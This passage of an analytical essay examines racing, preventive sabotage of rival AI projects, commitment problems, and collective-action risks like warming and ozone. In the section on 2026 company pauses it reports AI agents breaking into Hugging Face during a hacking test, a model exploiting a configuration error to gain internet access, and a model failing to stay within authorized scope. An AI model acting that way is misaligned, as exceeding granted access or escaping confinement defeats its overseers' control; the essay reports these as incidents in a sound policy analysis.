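In their model, *C* can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can outweigh the value of winning. They see this as an important departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because only the relative values of the three outcomes affect anyone's choice. A higher *C* therefore has the same effect as a lower enmity. A *C* of 4 corresponds to an enmity of 0.2, at which the leader in the older model would take full precautions with a lead of 0.2. The two stable outcomes have other causes, chiefly that each state has only two options and that chance helps to decide who wins.

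The model also uses "pause" in an odd sense, since a state that pauses can still build superintelligence. In the example with a lead, the leading state still has a 62 per cent chance of winning if it pauses while its rival races. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk at all. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether states would develop the technology carefully than whether they would stop.

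*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, every player loses the same amount in a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting. Making the catastrophe more likely therefore deters nobody and enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though the risk makes its expected value negative.

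The disagreement depends on whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. Restraint makes no difference if the rival is certain to run the same risk anyway, as in the bomb example where the rival is sure to test. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the risk because the cautious side may still win, and would then win safely.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives another reason to think racing adds to the danger. A developer is safe as long as it can control AI systems at least as capable as the ones it has built. Racing makes capability grow faster, which leaves less time at each level for safety research, including research done by the AI systems themselves. If this is right, the harm from a catastrophe does not fully cancel out when we compare racing with not racing, because racing makes the catastrophe more likely.

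Some models leave out the catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore always becomes less secure, and all countries cut safety to the minimum. But this measure of security doesn't fall if a country loses control of its AI, so the result follows from the assumption that governments care only about relative power.

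Real officials probably care about both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The government in the bomb example, whose fears were fairly modest, would accept a risk of similar size.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

In most of these models, players make one choice and can't change it later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

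Suppose that safety research moves at half of a firm's top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate of 1. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1. If both slow to the pace of safety research, the rate is 0.5. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to each firm's growth rate, and both firms prefer it if the disaster rate is below 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses 1 rather than 0.5, because its own contribution falls from 2 to 1 while its rival's progress reduces its profits as much as before.

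If disasters strike at a constant rate whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, these differences produce three cases. Below a rate of 0.5, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into racing or into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which both keep level with safety research. Above 1, pacing is still stable, but both firms always racing at full speed is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. A leader already far ahead of safety research may keep racing anyway, because safety would take too long to catch up.

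The low-risk case does not fit neatly into Bostrom's scheme. His test for Type-2a is whether the actors would have held back if they could have coordinated, and these two firms would not. Both prefer to race because a disaster would cost them only their future profits, while everyone else would bear the rest of the harm. A pact between the firms would not reduce the danger, so someone outside would have to impose a limit.

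Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the finding that ignorance is safest. In one version of their model, a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its system, so a firm that breaks away can build a lead before the other reacts. In part of the middle range, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough.

The two results are compatible. In the older model, a leader uses information only to learn how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When firms can respond to each other, each can also use information to catch the other cheating, and the prospect of being caught keeps both of them slow.

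### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy is close to the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

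In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

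Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Between these events, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh, who wrote their paper in response, report that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. They also mention critics who think government limits would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

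Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, which Axios covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

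The delay counts against the strict claim that competition compels AI companies to race. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it voluntarily gave up nearly half of it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had previously held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. Anthropic began holding Mythos back in the same month that it weakened its promise to pause.

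OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint. Each followed an incident that could have brought lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, so the company had self-interested reasons to stop. But these risks also discourage speed, and a race is less dangerous when accidents hurt the company that causes them than when they hurt only other people.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its delay. A critic writing on techtrenches.dev, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic alone knows the original start date and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, which included it among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors. The critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement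 in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Product releases continued in the meantime, and Anthropic released new versions of two models ten days before the listing on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the second essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Smaller-scale research also continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). However, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

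A cynic could conclude that the delay was good publicity for a newly listed company. If so, it is little evidence of Anthropic's conscience, but it is still evidence against the idea that companies are forced to race, because a company that profits from being seen to slow down has less reason to do so.

The better evidence for compulsion is the difference between what Amodei wants from everyone and what Anthropic does alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, and he says only a law can ensure wide compliance. A company that would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to do the same is in much the same position as the bomb makers who wished everyone would hold off.

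None of these pauses tests what a company would do if safety required more time than its lead allowed. The physicists in Castle Bravissimo needed ten years, about 87 times as long as Anthropic's six-week pause. Anthropic has said it will extend the pause if its security is not good enough by January, and an extension of several months would be a much harder test.

### A race that creates itself

Perhaps the companies and governments race largely because each believes the others will. The real history of the atomic bomb gives this objection some support. Many scientists on the American project justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, and the Americans expected Hitler to ignore the risk that a bomb would set off a runaway chain reaction. But according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed this possibility with Hitler. Bostrom notes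 that this may have further reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

The project began as a race against Germany, but most of the scientists kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans carried out the first test in July. If the calculations had still shown a 1 per cent risk of ignition then, fear of a German monopoly could not have justified taking it.

In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, with profits and risk held fixed, two firms will race if each expects the other to race and slow down if each expects the other to slow down. Both would be better off slowing down. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in the part of their model that resembles a stag hunt.

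Safety-minded developers may strengthen the belief. Anthropic's stated strategy is a "race to the top", setting an example of responsible practice that competitors feel pressure to copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to do this, which induces others to race too. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

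The usual answer is that a single firm cannot end the race by changing its mind. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader therefore does better by racing, even if it knows that both firms are trapped by their expectations. But slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, so in this example a small subsidy for caution or a small penalty for speed would be enough to change its decision.

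Some of the belief is also well founded. Roussel and colleagues recount that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A month earlier, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop it, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. An American firm had little reason to expect its Chinese competitors to stop. Expectations can still change, for instance through talks between governments or, more dangerously, threats to sabotage a rival's data centres.

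Whether a change of expectations would be enough depends on the size of the risk, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent figure from surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the real danger to a firm's profits is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower limit, the firms are racing because it is profitable, and each would continue even if it were sure that the other would agree to slow down.

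## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A government that cannot persuade a rival to slow its AI project could try to stop it by force, with hackers, saboteurs or missiles. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to keep the rival from becoming stronger. Even a government that trusted the rival's present leaders might be tempted to attack if it doubted that their assurances would still hold after a large shift in power.

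### The commitment problem

James Fearon explained in 1995 why that doubt can lead to war. A state that is growing stronger can offer its neighbour good terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep offering them once it is strong enough to impose worse ones. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his model as the canonical example of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail and lead to war, even between states that know everything about each other.

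Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and 9 in the future, and one of them is in decline. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning all 10 and loses 1 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 5 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to 10 per cent. That war would be over the remaining 9, and it would lose 0.9 from the fighting, so war would be worth nothing to it and the rising state would not have to offer anything to avoid one. The declining state therefore does better to attack, because waiting gets it at most 1, even if its rival concedes everything today.

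If the rising state also loses 1 by fighting, war is worth only 3 to it, and both sides would prefer a settlement that gave the declining state 6 and the rising state 4. But at least 5 of the declining state's 6 would have to come in the future, when the rising state would have no reason to hand it over.

If the declining state's chance of winning stayed at 60 per cent, a later war would be worth 4.5 to it. Its rival would have to offer at least that much, so waiting could be worth 5.5 and peace would hold. But because so much of the value is in the future, war becomes the better choice if the later chance of winning falls even slightly, to below about 54 per cent.

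The damage from fighting matters just as much. If war now did more than 5 in damage to the declining state, that state would rather wait and lose nearly everything later. Nuclear retaliation could easily do that much damage, so a nuclear power alarmed by a rival's AI would have good reason to look for a response short of war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is the obvious way to stop a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a superpower would disable a rival's project rather than let it build an AI that could dominate the superpower, or that might escape its makers' control and threaten everyone. They conclude that no superpower can expect to reach superintelligence alone, since each knows its rivals would do this. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes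 the position of the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, to find out what the rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils a training run. If that fails, a state can launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then bomb the data centres. The last step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They want governments to build data centres far from cities and to make the ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a hack for the start of a general war.

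The Cold War probably grew more stable when each side's missiles became hard to destroy, but MAIM depends on each side's AI projects staying easy to destroy. The two ideas are compatible because a hidden submarine protects its owner by being able to retaliate, which a data centre training a model can't do. But a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly and use its system before the attack comes.

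The ladder can replace war for the declining state only if the state can see the results of its sabotage and has time to try something else. Suppose that successful sabotage keeps the later chance of winning at 60 per cent, so that waiting is worth 5.5, and that failed sabotage leaves the state with 1. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working, it is worth 4.6 before counting its cost, which is less than the 5 from going to war at once. If the state can tell when sabotage has failed, and still has time to fight on the old terms, the value rises to 5.4.

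Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Whether sabotage would deter

Critics doubt that governments could see that much. Jason Ross Arnold points out that AI development is hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence carries these dangers with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them.

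MAIM does not cause intelligence errors, but it gives governments a reason to act on them. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance. If spies recognize 90 per cent of those bids and mistake 10 per cent of the other projects for bids, half of their alarms will be false. A government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would attack as many harmless projects as dangerous ones.

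Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, which they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

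But a national blackout is easy to recognize, whereas AI systems would probably take over research gradually, inside a company whose own managers might disagree about when it had happened. David Abecassis also fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would cover more ordinary research and so produce more false alarms.

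It is also unclear how long AI projects will remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

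Recent events support the view that data centre buildings are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

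Stopping an AI project is much harder than knocking out a commercial data centre, though. The attacker would have to know which buildings the project was using, and a trained model is a set of files that its developer can copy and store elsewhere. The victim could also rebuild in a safer place, as American officials expected China to do if the United States bombed its nuclear plants in 1964.

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who co-wrote *Striking First*, considers how a country might avert such attacks. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most valuable tasks. A country could fortify or hide its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. He adds that threats of retaliation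 work poorly against attacks that nobody can trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortification because rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. Both views have some merit. Fortifications make a project harder to attack once they are finished, but a rival that sees them being built has a reason to attack before then, so the commitment problem applies to the defences as well as to the AI.

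Rehman and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme. The state would lose about as much by giving up the programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will not stop. The rival would have to divert resources into defence and might choose less alarming research methods. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from sabotage or preparing for it, and if the threat fails to deter the rival, the attacker has to keep carrying it out.

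Each attack could then bring retaliation. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. Even if they are right, a state whose data centre has been attacked may still blame the attacker for starting the conflict.

Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would rather have a coalition threaten force against developers that break well-defined safety and security standards. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike, a risk he attributes partly to the lack of such standards. His approach would still require states to agree on the standards and find out who was breaking them.

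### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

The argument for sabotage depends on the winner of the race being able to dominate everyone else. Fearon, whose work shaped much of the logic of preventive war, doubts that the winner could. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that a country with nuclear weapons would remain too dangerous to invade, however good its enemy's AI.

He tries to identify some limits on what an AI could do. It could not predict a general's choice between two plans if the general tossed a coin in private. It could not be confident of destroying every enemy missile in a single attack, because so many things would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the real event. If it invented an almost perfect missile defence, the enemy could try smuggling small nuclear devices into its cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

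Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the missiles, though he suspects many problems would then be more serious than nuclear weapons. He also expects dangerous arms races if AI weakens anyone's ability to retaliate. But he thinks a decisive military advantage is too unlikely to justify attacking first, and worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or spread distrust.

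If he is right, the declining state's position is much better than in the numerical example. Its chance of winning a war would keep falling, but it could still destroy its rival's cities, so the rival could not take everything from it. The declining state would also suffer more from attacking now, since its rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Karl Mueller warns, however, that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is a fantasy. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives would be worst, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because speed leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. The newsletter Import AI says that advisers who convince government officials that AI will transform the world might also make them readier to attack.

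Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely. They find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. That is plausible, since a state with a monopoly would be attacking from a position of strength, as the United States would have been if it had acted on proposals to strike the Soviet Union or China.

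Some American analysts already want to plan for such attacks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that American officials run an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to intervene. Stokes said at an online event that agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a newspaper report quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!* The idea has been widely criticised as reckless, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

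Stokes himself argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable, and that AGI might not arrive at a definite or observable moment. A government that accepted both points would have less reason to fear waiting and would find it very hard to time an attack.

### Promising restraint from a position of strength

Patell and Guest ask how the leading country, which they take to be the United States, could make others less inclined to attack it. They imagine that AI gives that country a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way in every area of power. They define trampling as using that advantage to threaten another country's survival. The United States would have to convince its rivals in advance that it would not trample them.

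A country's promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals may be hard to trust for two reasons. A penalty large enough to restrain the country today may be trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. And even if its leaders promise sincerely, they may be replaced before the promise is tested, or change their minds when total dominance comes within reach.

Patell and Guest model this as a game in which the leading state is either restrained or aggressive and its rival cannot tell which. The rival decides whether to attack before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that if an aggressive leader trampled its rival, the leader would gain 50 and the rival would lose 100. The rival should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent.

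A large sacrifice made as a gesture of goodwill would not reassure the rival. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 70, because avoiding war now would also let it gain 50 later. The rival therefore can't infer restraint from the gesture, and should become suspicious if the sacrifice exceeds 20.

A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise works better, but in this example the penalty would have to be at least 50. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it, and other countries might be too weak to punish anyone. Patell and Guest therefore consider three more speculative mechanisms.

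With escrow, the leader would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest's best candidate is AI chips, which could stay in a foreign country indefinitely while the leader used them remotely. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a dominant state might take them back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the leader would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

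Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A leader armed mainly with these could not strike first, even if it wanted to. Its rivals would have to check that the restrictions were real and that it was not secretly building ordinary weapons as well. The sensors that detect aggression would also have to resist deception, because the owner might stage a fake attack to unlock its own weapons, or an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked.

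A restriction that disabled a missile when it entered a rival's airspace would be easier to build, because it would only require tracking the missile's location. But it would also prevent the missile from being used to retaliate, so a country that relied on the missile for deterrence would lose that deterrent as well as its ability to strike first.

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying some of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An enemy might trigger the mechanism with forged evidence. A manual override would guard against that, but the leader could use it to escape the punishment. The leader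 could also build new AI systems that the mechanism did not cover.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these today. They are more hopeful about modest measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike or training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, because a rival may already have several reasons to doubt that its sovereignty will be violated.

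Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 90 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The product is a 27 per cent chance of being trampled, which we can suppose is enough for the rival to attack. If modest measures cut the 90 per cent to 60, the chance of being trampled would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would wait, even though it would still think the United States more likely than not to abuse a decisive advantage. As AI improved, though, the rival would become surer that such an advantage was possible, and the same measures might no longer be enough.

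### From a damaged data centre to a devastated world

No plausible attack on data centres would by itself come close to Bostrom's threshold of over a billion deaths or a long-lasting halving of the world economy. Iran's strikes caused service outages. Even destroying every large AI data centre in China or the United States would cause a much smaller economic disaster than that.

The danger is that a nuclear power would retaliate and the fighting would spread. Bostrom's category covers such gambles, and most of the people exposed would live in countries that aren't in the race. Small risks would also add up. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold for some years until states build something more stable. If those years included ten acts of sabotage, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of such a war would be about 18 per cent.

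Sabotage could still make the world safer. If a project had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control, stopping it permanently would be worth a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. But a state that has lost a data centre will probably build another, perhaps faster and in greater secrecy. An attack that only delayed the project by a year or two would add a risk of war while barely reducing the risk from AI, unless somebody used the delay to make the AI safer or to reach an agreement.

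If an AI lead were decisive enough to let its owner find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, however, the owner would have the safe first strike that Bostrom imagined, and using it could pass the threshold directly. Fearon gives good reasons to think AI is unlikely to provide this ability. A government might still bomb a data centre for fear that its rival would gain the ability, and so start a nuclear war even if the rival would never have succeeded.

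## Damage done by many small actors: warming, ozone and competitive use of AI

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and together they devastate civilization. None of them can cause or risk a catastrophe alone, whereas one government or company can do so through a first strike, an AI race or an attack on a data centre.

### Worse global warming

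In 2019, when Bostrom wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5°C of warming between 2000 and 2100 without significant government action on emissions. He treats that as harmful but not a threat to civilization, so for his example he imagines that temperature responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide and the world warms by 15 or 20°C.

Bostrom then removes the ways to avoid disaster, as he did in his altered Cold War. In this scenario, fossil fuels are more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy is more expensive and harder to develop, so people burn more fossil fuels. Greenhouse gases build up with little visible effect before temperatures rise suddenly, so nobody gets much warning. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, is not feasible, so a few governments cannot use it to undo the damage done by billions of people.

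Bostrom admits in a note that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, because Cambrian air held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as today's. He suggests a less remote alternative involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them, and their effect on the climate might have been dramatic but delayed.

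A Type-2b disaster requires a motive that appeals to a large part of the population, such as money, status or convenience. If only a few people drove cars or cut down trees, it would hardly matter.

### What would tempt half the world

Suppose that almost anyone could take some action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, and that civilization falls if half the world's population takes it. If X were zero, few people would take it. Bostrom thinks that an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, which would fit with how little most people give to global charity. He adds that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

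Self-interest offers little protection. Suppose that the fall of civilization would cost a person 40 years' income, and that taking the action saves them 1 per cent of one year's. A purely selfish person should take it unless there is at least a 1 in 4,000 chance that their choice will decide whether civilization falls. That chance would be only about 1 in 112,000 even if eight billion people each decided by tossing a coin, which would make a near tie quite likely. Trust doesn't help much either. Someone who trusts everyone else to refrain can take the action without doing any damage, so the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

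More altruism would help, but less than one might expect. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took an X of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent to tempt half of them, this would save civilization only from technologies with an X between 1 and 2 per cent, since those with a lower X were already harmless and those with a higher X would still be fatal.

To see how narrow that band is, suppose X is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 100. If half of humanity gives in at 1 per cent, two thirds of such technologies destroy civilization. If they hold out until 2 per cent, 57 per cent of the technologies still do. The typical person would have to be willing to give up 10 per cent of a year's income to halve the original danger. Bostrom does mention that slightly kinder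 people might help indirectly by building a more cooperative society, which would then support stronger rules.

Lowering X is usually more promising. A government can tax the harmful action or make a harmless alternative cheaper, and neither requires people to become less selfish. The government doesn't need to watch everyone closely, because civilization survives even if almost half the population cheats. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so governments can punish polluters afterwards.

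The harder problem is getting governments to act. A country that would suffer 1 per cent of the world's damage from warming gets only 1 per cent of the benefit when it cuts its own emissions, but pays the whole cost. Each government therefore has much the same incentive to keep emitting as the individuals it governs.

### How governments dealt with ozone

CFCs posed a similar problem. They damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and more of that light causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. The CFCs from one refrigerator did little harm, but so many people wanted refrigerators that the damage added up. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out these chemicals, and every country has since ratified it. Bostrom contrasts its success with the world's efforts on global warming, which he says do not inspire confidence.

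The number of producers explains part of the difference. Fairly few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could cut off the supply without persuading billions of people to change their habits. Greenhouse gases come from industry, transport, farming and power stations all over the world.

Substitutes mattered at least as much. Chemical companies could replace CFCs in most uses at a cost that buyers of refrigerators barely noticed, so X fell close to zero. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and factories. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, which has lowered X for electricity and cars, but replacing fossil fuels in steel, cement and long flights remains difficult.

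The Montreal Protocol also restricts members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside. Suppose a country saves 1 unit by staying out but loses 3 units times the share of the world economy that has joined. It is better off joining once members make up more than a third of the world economy, and each new member gives the rest more reason to follow. Trade penalties can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which countries want to join if enough others do. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target and contains no trade penalties.

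The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, helps to assess the results. According to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next one is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable published by the American agency NOAA.

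A small ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of recovery. WMO (2025) attributed the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation, but credited the long-term improvement to international action. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the improvement is slow because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. The Antarctic ozone layer may take nearly 80 years from the signing of the treaty to recover. If the damage had also been catastrophic and slow to appear, as in Bostrom's altered climate, a ban introduced when harm first became visible could have come far too late.

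Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. So far 164 parties have ratified it, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Governments have found it easier to agree on hydrofluorocarbons, which have few producers and ready substitutes, than on fossil fuels.

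Governments did all this without a world authority. Bostrom's definition requires that the combined damage amount to devastation in the semi-anarchic default condition. By that standard, ozone depletion was never a Type-2b vulnerability, however bad it might have become, because the semi-anarchic world could stop it. An observer in 1980 could not have known this, since it depended on how much substitutes would cost and whether governments would agree.

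### Structural risks from AI

People worried about AI have often divided its dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives around it, or when existing incentives lead people to use it dangerously. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start the war, though historians still debate how much. The railways did not malfunction and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

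Some of their examples resemble Type-2a, such as using AI to find a rival's missiles and submarines. AI could also give governments more reason to break into each other's computer networks before a conflict starts. The pressure to adopt autonomous weapons is closer to the pressure in an AI race. Bob Work, a former American defence official, said that the United States would probably adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed.

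Job losses and the erosion of privacy are closer to Type-2b. Many companies each replace a few workers with software or collect a little more data about their customers, and no single company's decision makes much difference.

Other structural risks fit neither type. AI may favour large companies so strongly that one of them gains a monopoly, but the harm then comes from one firm's success, which need not destroy anything. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 does not fit either. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Rivalry led them to risk other people's lives, much as in Bostrom's altered bomb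 test, but on a vastly smaller scale.

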